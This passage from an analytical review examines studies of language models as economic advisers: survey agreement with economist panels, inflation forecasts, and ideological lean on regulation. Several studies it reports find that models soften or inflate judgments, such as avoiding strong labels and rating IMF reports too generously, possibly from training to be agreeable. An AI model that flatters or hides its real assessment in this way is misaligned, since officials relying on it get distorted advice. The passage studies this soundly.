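Counting both kinds of agreement, the models agreed with propositions about as often as economists with an opinion did (60.0% against 56.5%), but without using the stronger label. They disagreed more often (27.5% against 17.9%) and chose "Uncertain" half as often. The models also differed widely from one another. Grok 4.1 answered "Disagree" to 43.7% of the propositions and "Uncertain" to fewer than 1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Uncertain" to about a third.

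Avoiding "Strongly Agree" lowers the exact match rate, because a model that never uses it misses every proposition where it was the economists' most common choice. The share of answers within one step of the economists' most common choice is a fairer measure of whether a model is on the same side as the economists, and 10 of the 15 models scored above 90% on it.

### Propositions that divide economists

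The models matched the panel less often when its members disagreed. Gürdal and Torul measured the average distance between the models' answers and the modal vote, counting one step on the five-point scale as 1. The distance grew by 0.43 for each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, and by 0.16 for each 20-percentage-point increase in the share of economists who were uncertain.

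Distances were slightly larger for recent propositions. About three-quarters of that trend disappeared when the researchers controlled for disagreement among economists, and the rest was indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that models fail on contested questions rather than on recent ones as such.

Part of this result comes from how divided the panel is. If 80% of a panel agrees with a proposition, a well-informed economist will usually give the modal answer. If 35% agree and 33% are uncertain, one or two votes decide which answer is modal, and the same economist will often miss it. Pairs of economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the most settled third of the propositions and 31.2% of the time on the most contested third. Even a model that reasoned perfectly would match the panel less often on contested propositions, so a lower score on them is weak evidence about how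 well a model reasons. Interest rate decisions are contested in the same way when the committee is divided.

The confidence ratings are more worrying, because an adviser's confidence is useful to a central bank only if it falls when the answer is doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its stated confidence noticeably when economists disagreed, but Grok 4.1 barely did. Claude 3 Haiku was almost equally confident whether or not its answer matched the panel's.

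### Testing for memory at the training cutoff

The panel's answers are public, so a model's training data may include them or the newspaper debates behind them. The data can't include propositions that the Clark Center published after the model's training cutoff. If memorization improves the model's match with the panel, the match should worsen abruptly at that date.

Gürdal and Torul looked for such a jump in two models old enough for many later propositions to have accumulated. Using a regression discontinuity design, they fitted one line to the errors in the year and a half before the cutoff and another to the errors in the year and a half after it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. This design assumes that nothing else about the propositions changed at that point.

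Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 of a step at its cutoff. A jump that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the cutoff made no difference, which suggests that part of the model's agreement with economists came from memory. Claude 3 Haiku's error fell by an estimated 0.053, well within the range of chance. The test could easily have missed a small jump, so this result doesn't establish that Haiku reasoned its way to the answers. The other 13 models, including all the newer ones, had too few propositions after their cutoffs for a reliable test.

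### Scoring the written reasons

Gürdal and Torul suspected that training had taught the models to avoid strong labels, so they also looked for conviction in the written reasons. Their method, semantic similarity rating, adapts a technique other researchers developed to simulate customers' intentions to buy a product.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote five reference statements for each proposition, one typical justification for each of the five answers. A second program turned these statements and the models' own reasons into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. Gürdal and Torul then converted the similarities into probabilities and averaged them into a single score:

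$$\pi_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(\cos(e_m, r_k)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} \exp(\cos(e_m, r_j)/T)} \qquad\qquad \hat{v}_m = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,\pi_{m,k}$$

$e_m$ is the embedding of model $m$'s reasons, and $r_k$ is the embedding of the reference statement for answer $k$, where 1 stands for "Strongly Disagree" and 5 for "Strongly Agree". The probability $\pi_{m,k}$ measures how strongly the reasons point to answer $k$, and $\hat{v}_m$ is the expected vote. $T$ works like the sampling temperature. At the value used, 0.01, an answer is 2.7 times as probable as another whose similarity is 0.01 lower.

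Suppose a model's reasons have a similarity of 0.70 to the "Agree" statement, 0.69 to "Strongly Agree", 0.66 to "Uncertain", 0.62 to "Disagree" and 0.60 to "Strongly Disagree". The formula gives 72% to "Agree", 27% to "Strongly Agree", 1% to "Uncertain" and almost nothing to the other two. The expected vote is 4.25, a little stronger than "Agree".

Scoring the models' reasons this way gave "Strongly Agree" an average probability of 22.3%, although the models chose that label only 0.1% of the time. "Strongly Disagree" had an average probability of 13.9%, compared with 2.7% of the models' choices. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models have strong opinions that their chosen labels don't show, probably because of the training that makes chatbots agreeable.

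A simpler explanation is that the score is imprecise. Using it lowered total agreement from 60.0% to 46.5% and raised total disagreement from 27.5% to 34.8%. If the score only uncovered hidden conviction, it would have moved probability from "Agree" to "Strongly Agree" and left total agreement unchanged. Some models' reasons therefore scored as opposing a proposition those models had accepted. Opposite arguments can have similar embeddings when they use the same vocabulary, and one or two sentences provide little evidence of how strongly a model agrees or disagrees.

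The models' scored reasons also match the economists' answers less often than their plain votes do. When rounded to the nearest label, the scores matched the panel's answer between 28.5% and 38.3% of the time. Gürdal and Torul compare these scores with the economists' votes, so it is unclear how extreme an economist's written reasons would look under the same method. Another problem is that a Claude model wrote the standard the researchers used to score three Claude models and their competitors.

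### Which economists the models resemble

American economists sometimes call colleagues who trust markets "freshwater", after the universities near the Great Lakes, and those more open to government intervention "saltwater", after the universities on the coasts. Gürdal and Torul classed panel members at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. For each proposition, they checked whether a model's answer matched each economist's. They used a regression to estimate how much more often the model agreed with each group than with economists at other institutions, comparing only responses to the same proposition and controlling for whether the economist had won a Nobel prize.

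| Extra chance of a match, in percentage points | Freshwater | Saltwater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.78 | 1.85 | 1.93 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.77 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.24 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.61 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 1.89 | −0.09 |

The paper reports a freshwater bias in 13 of 15 models, based on a statistically significant difference between economists at Chicago and Hoover and those at places such as Yale and Princeton. Comparing freshwater with saltwater economists is closer to what most readers would understand by a market-oriented tilt, and the freshwater advantage was larger than the saltwater one in only 10 of the 15 models. Judging by the published standard errors, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a gap between the two that is clearly too large to be due to chance.

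Even the clear gaps may not reflect ideology. The regressions appear to include the 17.9% of responses in which an economist gave no opinion, which no model could match. A group that abstained less often or seldom answered "Strongly Agree" would look closer to the models even if its views were no closer. All 15 models matched confident economists less often than hesitant ones, by an average of 1.85 percentage points for each extra point of confidence. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to confident economists holding minority views, but it could also be because confident economists choose the strong labels that models avoid.

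The models' written reasons lean the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote answers to the propositions in the style of three real economists, including John Cochrane of Hoover and Daron Acemoglu of MIT. On the 346 propositions where the imitations of Cochrane and Acemoglu were at least two steps apart, the scored reasons of 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. Only Grok 4.1 was closer to that of Cochrane, and only marginally. This fits better with the left-leaning weights that Chupilkin found and with other researchers' reports of errors that favor government intervention. But the result depends on how accurately Claude imitated two people, and on the same imprecise scoring. The effects are small and point in opposite directions, so the study doesn't establish that models as a group lean towards either school.

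All 15 models leaned towards American opinion, matching the US panel more often than the European one. The gap was 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. The lean could matter to the ECB, whose mandate differs from the Fed's.

### Macroeconomic and financial propositions

The study includes 107 propositions on macroeconomics and 138 on finance. On macroeconomics, the models answered "Disagree" about 28% of the time, roughly double the economists' rate. The models' average across all subjects was only slightly lower, at 24.8%, so most of the difference reflects how often they disagree in general.

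The comparison also doesn't show whether the models are hawkish or dovish. Disagreement can mean either, since someone who disagrees that "the Fed should raise rates faster" is probably dovish, while someone who disagrees that "the Fed has raised rates too far" is probably hawkish. To measure a tilt in advice on rates, a researcher would have to mark which answer to each proposition favors a higher rate, and Gürdal and Torul did not publish such a coding. The financial propositions have the same problem, because agreement sometimes favors stricter rules and sometimes looser ones.

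On finance, the models chose "Uncertain" 14.8% of the time, more than on any other subject but well below the economists' average of 21% for the whole study. Gürdal and Torul also sorted the propositions into 26 topics. On the most contested ones, particularly in finance and macroeconomics, the models' match rate fell sharply, in some cases below 40%, while their confidence stayed high.

All 15 models also matched economists less often on propositions about what somebody should do than on propositions about facts. The difference ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3. A keyword search identified the 134 "should" propositions, so the division is rough. Because a rate decision is a "should" question, a match rate averaged over all 885 propositions probably overstates how closely a model would follow economists on it. The result doesn't show whether the difference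 comes from the weights models give to policy goals or from their beliefs about the economy.

### Fifteen models with similar opinions

The clearest difference between the two groups is that the models agreed with one another more than the economists did. On average, two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of the propositions, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most contested third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0% for models and 31.2% for economists.

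Part of the gap in agreement arises because the models use fewer labels. Two people picking answers at random would agree about 44% of the time if they followed the models' average proportions, and 28% if they followed the economists'. The models agree 26 percentage points more often than chance and the economists 11 points more, so a large difference remains.

Asking models from several companies produces answers that are hardly more varied than asking models from one. Two models from the same developer agreed 70.8% of the time, and two from different developers agreed 69.2% of the time. So when ChatGPT and Claude both voted in Fitzgerald's informal committee to hold the rate, the second vote added less information than a second economist's would have.

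### Forecasts as accurate as the experts' but less varied

Two advisers with the same weights and beliefs will recommend different rates if one expects more inflation. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested GPT-4o's expectations by having it take the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which experts predict euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment each quarter. They searched a public collection of 370 million invented character descriptions and used the 2,368 they kept, all describing neutral experts on European monetary policy, as persona prompts. For each of 50 survey rounds from 2013 to 2025, the model also received the latest economic data and the ECB's most recent press release before making its forecasts.

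The table compares the median forecasts with what happened between 2013 and 2023. The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters in a typical round, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Forecast | GPT-4o's error | Experts' error | GPT-4o's spread | Experts' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.243 |
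| Growth, next year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.046 | 0.296 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the experts, but its 2,368 personas gave almost identical answers. In most cases, the middle half of their answers were exactly the same. Removing the personas changed the average error by 0.01 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o's forecasts for next year's inflation had a narrow spread, but their typical error was 23 times that spread, while the experts' error was four times theirs. Both sets of forecasts were too tightly clustered, but disagreement among the GPT-4o personas was an especially poor guide to the risk of a mistake.

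Personas helped in a similar experiment with the American version of the survey. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, built personas from the education, employers and careers of the real participants. Leaving out these details raised errors in the growth forecasts by 4% to 15%, while leaving out the human panel's previous median forecast raised them by 53% to 757%. The model's accuracy therefore depended heavily on the economists it was supposed to match, and a central bank that dismissed its forecasters would lose that input.

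Other simulations also produced too little disagreement, including those in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents* (Lin, Sun and Yan, 2025), whose agents had much more elaborate designs than a persona prompt. The most informative evidence on the cause comes from *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 predicted 6,075 survey answers from chief financial officers rating their optimism about the American economy. When the prompt contained only facts about the person and the company, the model's answers were 26% as spread out as the real ones. Adding the person's own earlier answers raised this to 90%. Past answers are evidently much more useful than a job title and a biography for predicting how one forecaster differs from another.

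### Accuracy on events the model may remember

Most of the ECB survey rounds took place before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so its training data may have included the outcomes. Iadisernia and Camassa found no general decline in accuracy in the six rounds after the cutoff, although six rounds are too few to be conclusive. In those rounds, the model's error for current-year inflation was 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for the experts. For the following year's inflation, the model's error was 0.13 points, compared with 0.19 for the experts.

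Telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't solve the problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a set of economic figures and told them to use no other knowledge from after a certain date. They then repeated the request with the same figures but a supposed current date long after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would give the same forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

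In one of their examples, the prompt gives the date as May 2005 and the Fed's policy rate as 3.0%, and the model has to forecast the rate a year later. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, forecast 5.0%, reasoning from inflation, growth and the Fed's habits in the 1990s. The Fed did raise its rate to 5.0% in May 2006. The reasoning is sensible and may have produced the forecast, but the model may instead have recalled the 2006 rate from its training data, and the correct answer doesn't show which happened.

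A live test avoids this difficulty. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models with web search to estimate 16 American economic statistics every hour in the weeks before their official release, from December 2025 to May 2026. GPT-5 tied with the median forecast of the professional economists whom Bloomberg surveys. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models did somewhat worse. The score gives most weight to the statistics that move share prices, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to a central bank.

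The models were weak on inflation. Two measures of consumer prices and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall against the economists. In early April 2026, GPT-5 estimated annual inflation for March at about 2.7%, then raised its estimate to around 3% two days before the official figure came out. Under the Taylor rule, that revision adds 45 basis points to the recommended rate.

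### Optimism depends on the model and the question

In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Ganum and Atashbar (2026) found that models rated the IMF's regular reports on member countries' economies more generously than economists did. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, rated how well the reports analyze the links between the financial system and the rest of the economy, on a scale from 1 to 4. IMF economists answered the same questions.

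In 71% to 75% of cases, the three more advanced models agreed with the economists on whether a 2024 report deserved at least a 3. The models' ratings were higher on average and closer together, mainly because they seldom gave low marks. Economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points below those on advanced economies, while GPT-5 rated them 0.41 points lower. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that training to be helpful may discourage criticism, or that the models reward a report for mentioning a risk without judging the analysis. They also note that the economists may have graded reports relative to one another, while the models were given one report at a time.

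Models that rate documents too favorably don't necessarily forecast low inflation. Their ratings could still harm financial regulation, because a supervisor who relied on them would fail to spot some of the weakest analyses of banking risk.

Models can be less optimistic than people. In the study by Graham and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rated the economic outlook at 56.6 out of 100 on average, while the real financial officers gave it 60.1. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested the probability judgments of 16 models with 60 pairs of inverted scenarios. Fourteen models leaned towards good outcomes, and the other two, both from Anthropic, leaned towards bad ones. The size and direction of the lean varied far more between models than between the ten languages tested. A central bank that switched suppliers could therefore change the direction of its adviser's error without noticing.

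An older experiment found a pessimistic error on inflation. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now-obsolete 2023 model, answer the Bank of England's household survey. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the rise in British inflation. The prompts described each real respondent and gave recent price increases for food, energy and other goods. With the temperature set high to imitate the variety of human answers, the model's average estimate of inflation in February 2023 was 9.4%. The households' average estimate was 8.6%, and actual inflation was 9.2%.

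Expectations for later years differed more. Households expected inflation to fall to about 3.8% in two years, while the model predicted 5.6%. Food prices strongly affected the model's predictions, as they do people's. In the version that the Bank of England published in June 2026, Anesti and colleagues add that the model's sensitivity to some prices had unexplained kinks, and conclude that it lacked a consistent model of inflation.

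In a side test that remains relevant to newer systems, Anesti and colleagues asked successive OpenAI models about current inflation without supplying any price data. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of release, even among models with the same official cutoff. They suspect that later rounds of training had exposed the models to the public debate about high prices. British inflation fell quickly after its peak, so a model that assumed it was still high would have kept recommending high interest rates for too long.

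### From the forecast to the rate

Under the Taylor rule, an optimistic forecaster can recommend higher or lower rates than a realist, depending on the state of the economy. Suppose an optimist expects inflation and output each to miss their targets by half as much as a realist expects. With a natural rate of 1%, the rule gives these results.

| Economy | Realist's inflation and output gap | Realist's rate | Optimist's inflation and output gap | Optimist's rate | Difference |
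|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 4%, +1 | 6.5% | 3%, +0.5 | 4.75% | −175 basis points |
| High inflation, weak output | 3%, −1 | 4.0% | 2.5%, −0.5 | 3.5% | −50 basis points |
| Slump | 1%, −2 | 0.5% | 1.5%, −1 | 1.75% | +125 basis points |

An optimist sounds dovish when inflation is high and hawkish in a slump because she expects the economy to return to normal without much help. Researchers who tested her in only one of these conditions would mistake her forecast for a policy preference.

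Pessimism about inflation has the simpler effect of raising the recommended rate. If a central bank had used GPT-3.5's two-year forecast of 5.6% instead of the households' 3.8%, the Taylor rule would have given a rate 2.7 percentage points higher. Neither figure is a professional forecast, but the calculation shows how much a forecasting error can raise the rate even when the weights stay the same.

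Whether optimism leads an adviser to support or oppose regulation also depends on what the adviser is optimistic about. An adviser who is optimistic about factory safety sees little reason for a new rule, while one who expects the rule to work well supports it.

Forecasts that vary little make the advice look more certain, even if the average recommendation stays the same. If everyone on a committee follows the Taylor rule, the experts' spread of 0.243 points on next year's inflation becomes a spread of 36 basis points in their preferred rates, more than one ordinary rate change. GPT-4o's spread of 0.041 points becomes only 6 basis points, so a committee of its personas would nearly always vote unanimously. Its typical error of 0.95 points would have put that unanimous choice about 140 basis points away from the rate that a correct forecast implied.

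False certainty can also change the rate itself, depending on the loss function. With the squared loss $L$ and known effects of policy, the best rate depends only on the average forecast, not on the spread. A policymaker who fears bad outcomes more than average ones also needs the spread. Suppose inflation is normally distributed with a mean of 3%. If the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, inflation has about a 16% chance of exceeding 4%, which might justify a higher rate as insurance. If the standard deviation is instead GPT-4o's spread of 0.041, that chance is practically zero, and the case for insurance disappears although the real risk has not changed.

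## Whether models favour more or less regulation

Unlike recommendations on interest rates, recommendations on regulation don't fall on a single scale. A model may recommend tighter limits on factory emissions and looser planning rules for new housing, and averaging the two answers would make it look neutral even though it takes a clear position on each. Even within one area, "more regulation" can be ambiguous. A law that forces a dominant phone maker to admit rival app stores adds a rule for the phone maker but removes an obstacle for its competitors.

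### Five areas to keep apart

A study of whether models favour more or less regulation should report separate results for at least finance, labour, the environment, product markets and technology. Chupilkin's regulation scenario combined three of these areas in one package, so its scores can't be split by area. The type of evidence also differs from area to area.

| Area | Example of a stricter rule | What researchers have tested |
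|---|---|---|
| Finance | banks must hold more capital | beliefs about causes and effects in financial economics |
| Labor | a higher minimum wage | beliefs about causes and effects in labor economics |
| Environment | a lower limit on emissions | opinions, and the weight a model gives to pollution |
| Product markets | a license to open a pharmacy | only a package that mixes several areas |
| Technology | compulsory safety tests for AI | which goals a model notices in a policy document |

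None of these tests includes a choice between a stricter and a looser version of the same rule, which would be the closest equivalent to asking a model for an interest rate.

### Predicting what a policy does

In the largest test, which concerns beliefs, Lee, Yun and colleagues (*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, 2026) asked 20 models to predict the effects of policies and other economic changes that economists had already measured. They started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding links a cause, such as a higher minimum wage, to an outcome, such as employment, in a particular setting. The verified answer is the direction of the effect reported in the original paper: positive, negative, mixed, or no significant effect.

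Most of these findings have nothing to do with ideology. To pick out the ones that do, Lee and colleagues gave each cause and outcome to four models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families. They asked what direction a supporter of government intervention would expect and what direction a supporter of free markets would expect. They counted a finding as contested if the majority answers to the two questions differed. This produced 1,056 contested findings, about a tenth of the total. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of them, the free-market expectation in 371, and neither in 178.

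The 20 models then read a description of each setting, without the result, and predicted the direction of the result. They did worse on contested findings than on the rest. The 13 proprietary models got 60.8% of contested findings right and 74.5% of the others. The seven open models, which anyone can download, got 51.7% and 63.8% right, respectively.

The 20 models were also more accurate, on average, when the published result matched the interventionist expectation (70.3%) than when it matched the market one (59.8%). Seventeen of the 20 did better on the interventionist findings. The table shows some of these 17 and the three exceptions.

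| Model | Right when evidence favors intervention | Right when evidence favors markets | Gap in points | Lean of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
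| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The last column is the number of wrong answers on the interventionist side minus the number on the market side, as a percentage of all wrong answers. It was positive for 15 of the 20 models, and averaged +2.3 for proprietary models and +7.3 for open ones.

The neutral point on that scale is below zero, because a model can make an interventionist error only where the interventionist answer is wrong, and there are fewer findings of that kind. A model that erred equally often in both groups, and chose the opposite side whenever it erred, would score (371 − 507)/878, or −15.5%. A score slightly above zero is therefore a stronger interventionist lean than it looks. When Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of findings from each side, the number of models with a positive score rose from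 15 to 18.

The gap was largest in healthcare (20.2 points), followed by welfare and redistribution (14.7), and smallest in trade (1.0). Labor and financial regulation fell in between. The groups are broader than their names suggest. "Financial regulation", for example, covers every finding that the journals' subject codes place in financial economics, including those about how companies pay dividends. Environmental economics and industrial organization, the study of competition and market entry, have no group of their own.

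### Could the papers or the labels explain the gap?

Models assigned the ideological labels, which is a weakness. Lee and colleagues had two economics professors review 126 of the labels, and one accepted 93.6% of them and the other 98.4%. But the professors saw each label and only had to say whether it was valid, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the findings independently.

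The labeling models were also given each paper's title. They were not given its result, but a title can reveal the result or prompt a model to recall a famous study. If the labeling models tended to credit well-known results to the interventionist side, the interventionist group would contain more famous papers. The tested models would be more likely to have memorized those papers, so the accuracy gap would appear without any bias in their economic reasoning. Lee and colleagues list separating memory from reasoning as a next step.

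The researchers checked whether the gap arose because the market-side findings were harder. GPT-5 mini rated each finding's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared 352 findings from each side, matched by difficulty rating and subject. The gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5. It also remained when they tested five other wordings of the prompt on 16 of the models.

Neither check addresses a simpler explanation, that the evidence itself supports the interventionist side more often. The published result favoured that side in 57.7% of the 878 findings. When the models chose one of the two sides, they chose the interventionist one 59.5% of the time on average, less than two points more.

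A model with an accurate sense of the literature and no political bias would also score higher on interventionist findings than on market ones. Suppose it knows 36% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist side 57.7% of the time. It will be right on 73% of the interventionist findings and 63% of the market ones. The proprietary models averaged 72.5% and 64.1%. If it knows only 18% of the answers and guesses the rest in the same way, it will score 65% and 53%, close to the open models' 66.1% and 51.9%. Matching the findings by difficulty wouldn't remove this effect, because the model would still guess in the same proportions.

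This explanation fits the averages better than it fits individual models. Qwen 3-8B's gap of 20 points is about twice what such guessing would produce at its level of accuracy. Guessing would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a gap of almost 10 points in the interventionist direction, but it had a small gap in the market direction, so it leans towards markets compared with the journals. Training after the first stage also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues tested two Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one model and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other.

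The journals are also an imperfect benchmark. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that economists choose which questions to study and that some results are easier to publish than others. If this selection favors findings that support intervention, a model that learned from the journals would have the same bias and still score well.

### One example as a correction

Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the models by showing them one solved example from a related paper before each question. The example was either uncontested or a contested one whose result favored one side. They conclude that one example does not reliably remove the asymmetry. For instance, where the market answer was correct, models gave it 4.6 percentage points less often after a market-side example than with no example.

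Their accuracy figures suggest a different reading. The table shows the average accuracy gap between interventionist and market findings, in percentage points.

| Example shown | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.5 | +14.2 |
| Uncontested | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Favors intervention | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Favors markets | −3.0 | −1.7 |

The gap nearly disappears with any example and reverses slightly with a market-side one, but the rows cover different sets of questions. The first row covers all 878 findings, while the last two cover only findings that had a suitable example, between 125 and 158 on each side. These smaller sets may have had little gap even without examples, so the experiment can't show whether examples reduce it. Asking the same questions with and without an example would settle this.

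### From beliefs to recommendations

Wrong beliefs about policy can bias a model's advice even if it weighs outcomes ideally. But Lee and colleagues tested models only on the direction of effects, and most arguments about regulation also depend on their size. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, a factory safety rule that costs 80 million a year is worth it if it saves ten lives a year but not if it saves six, even though the direction of the effect is the same.

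Rozado (2025) had models write thousands of policy recommendations for the United States on subjects such as Social Security, immigration, voting rights and gun rights, for *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. GPT-4o mini labelled each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. All the conversational models produced mostly left-leaning recommendations. So did the base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, but their lean was generally milder.

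The approach lets the models write freely instead of choosing from fixed answers, but the result depends on where GPT-4o mini puts the center. If GPT-4o mini treats a centrist recommendation as left-leaning, every model looks further left than it is. GPT-4o mini also had one of the largest interventionist gaps in Lee and colleagues' study, although we can't infer from that how it labels other people's views.

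Rozado combined these labels with three other measures: how closely the models' vocabulary matched that of each party in Congress, how positively they wrote about politicians, and how they scored on political quizzes. In his combined ranking of 20 chatbots, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the most biased. However, few of the subjects he lists are regulatory, and answers favouring easier voter registration and stricter gun laws don't show how a model would answer questions about bank capital.

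### The Washington Post audit and a reply

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published an audit of six newer chatbots, which classified each answer as containing only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya comes from the right-wing platform Gab, which advertises it as built on conservative principles. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers, making a Google model the most balanced of the six, whereas two Google models came last in Rozado's 2025 ranking. The methods differ too much to show how far Gemini changed, but one year's ranking is clearly a poor guide to the next year's.

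Some of the audit's questions relate to economic policy. For example, GPT-5.5's answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer. Other questions were about the death penalty, transgender rights and military conquest.

A critic repeated the audit on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and objected to its method. The *Post* had told the models to write untitled essays at a ninth-grade level in at most 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The critic also argued that some of the positions counted as right-wing, such as conquering territory for its resources, have little support among Republicans. For the last row of the table, the critic kept only questions where at least 30% of each party supports the answer meant to represent it.

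| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeated without any writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Because an answer can mention both sides and still prefer one, the critic then had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers in the last row more strictly. By this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. The reply therefore refutes the claim that these models usually hide one side of an argument, but not the claim that GPT-5.5 leans left. The critic accepts that it does, mostly to a moderate degree. An official who uses such a model would see the opposing case but still tend to get a recommendation from one side.

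### Can an accurate answer be partisan?

The critic's third objection was that the evidence sometimes favors one party. Economists have found that tariffs usually do harm, and the critic pointed out that most Republicans said so before Donald Trump. A model that repeated this finding in 2010 would have sounded conservative, but a model that repeats it today contradicts the Republican position, even if its evidence and reasoning are the same. The Decoder makes a similar point about questions on which right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus.

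A model that got all 878 findings in Lee and colleagues' data right would take the interventionist side in 58% of them. Scored against an even split, it would show a lean towards intervention without having made a mistake. But it would take the market side in the other 42%, so the evidence can't justify favouring intervention every time.

The objection holds only for the factual part of an answer. A model that predicts how many deaths the factory safety rule would prevent is not taking sides. If it recommends the rule, it is also judging how to weigh the rule's benefits against its drawbacks. Informed people differ on that judgment, and an accurate prediction doesn't make it neutral. GPT-5.5's support for a single public health insurer also depends partly on how much one values equal access against choice and lower taxes.

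An answer can also be slanted by what it leaves out, even if every statement in it is true. Stanford's business school describes a study by Andrew Hall and colleagues in which users read a chatbot's argument for abolishing the death penalty and perceived it as left-leaning. The argument mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. An adviser on regulation would be slanted in the same way if it described a rule's benefits accurately but left out its drawbacks.

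### Different models notice different parts of a rule

Omissions of this kind can arise before anyone asks for a recommendation. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models read policy documents about AI and related technology. The models scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each document addressed 31 topics, including export controls and whistleblower protection. The researchers grouped the topics into five goals: national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy.

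The models usually agreed on a document's main goal and disagreed about the rest. For the AI provisions of an American defense bill, GPT-5.2 gave safety a score of 46, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each gave it 43.75. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave national security 38.75 and scored both competition and civil rights at zero. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both scored competition at 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored industrial policy at 2.5, and Grok 4.1 scored it at 0.

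Carvão and colleagues give weak evidence that these concentrated scores flatten a document's complexity. They compare them with the scores from their own method, which gave the same law 50 for competition and 39 for industrial policy. But that method measures how similar a document's words are to the description of each topic, and most of its scores fall between 40 and 65 whatever the document. It also doesn't distinguish a provision that imposes a duty from one that grants an exemption. The disagreement among the six models is better evidence, although it comes from a single prompt.

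The disagreement matters when officials rely on a model's reading. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), by the same researchers, describes three chatbots' analyses of a Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI. ChatGPT and Claude identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok treated it mainly as an export control. An official with only Grok's analysis would weigh the lost exports against a shorter list of benefits. She might then repeal a rule she would have kept after reading the other analyses, even if nobody involved preferred deregulation.

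### Government agencies that already use AI on rules

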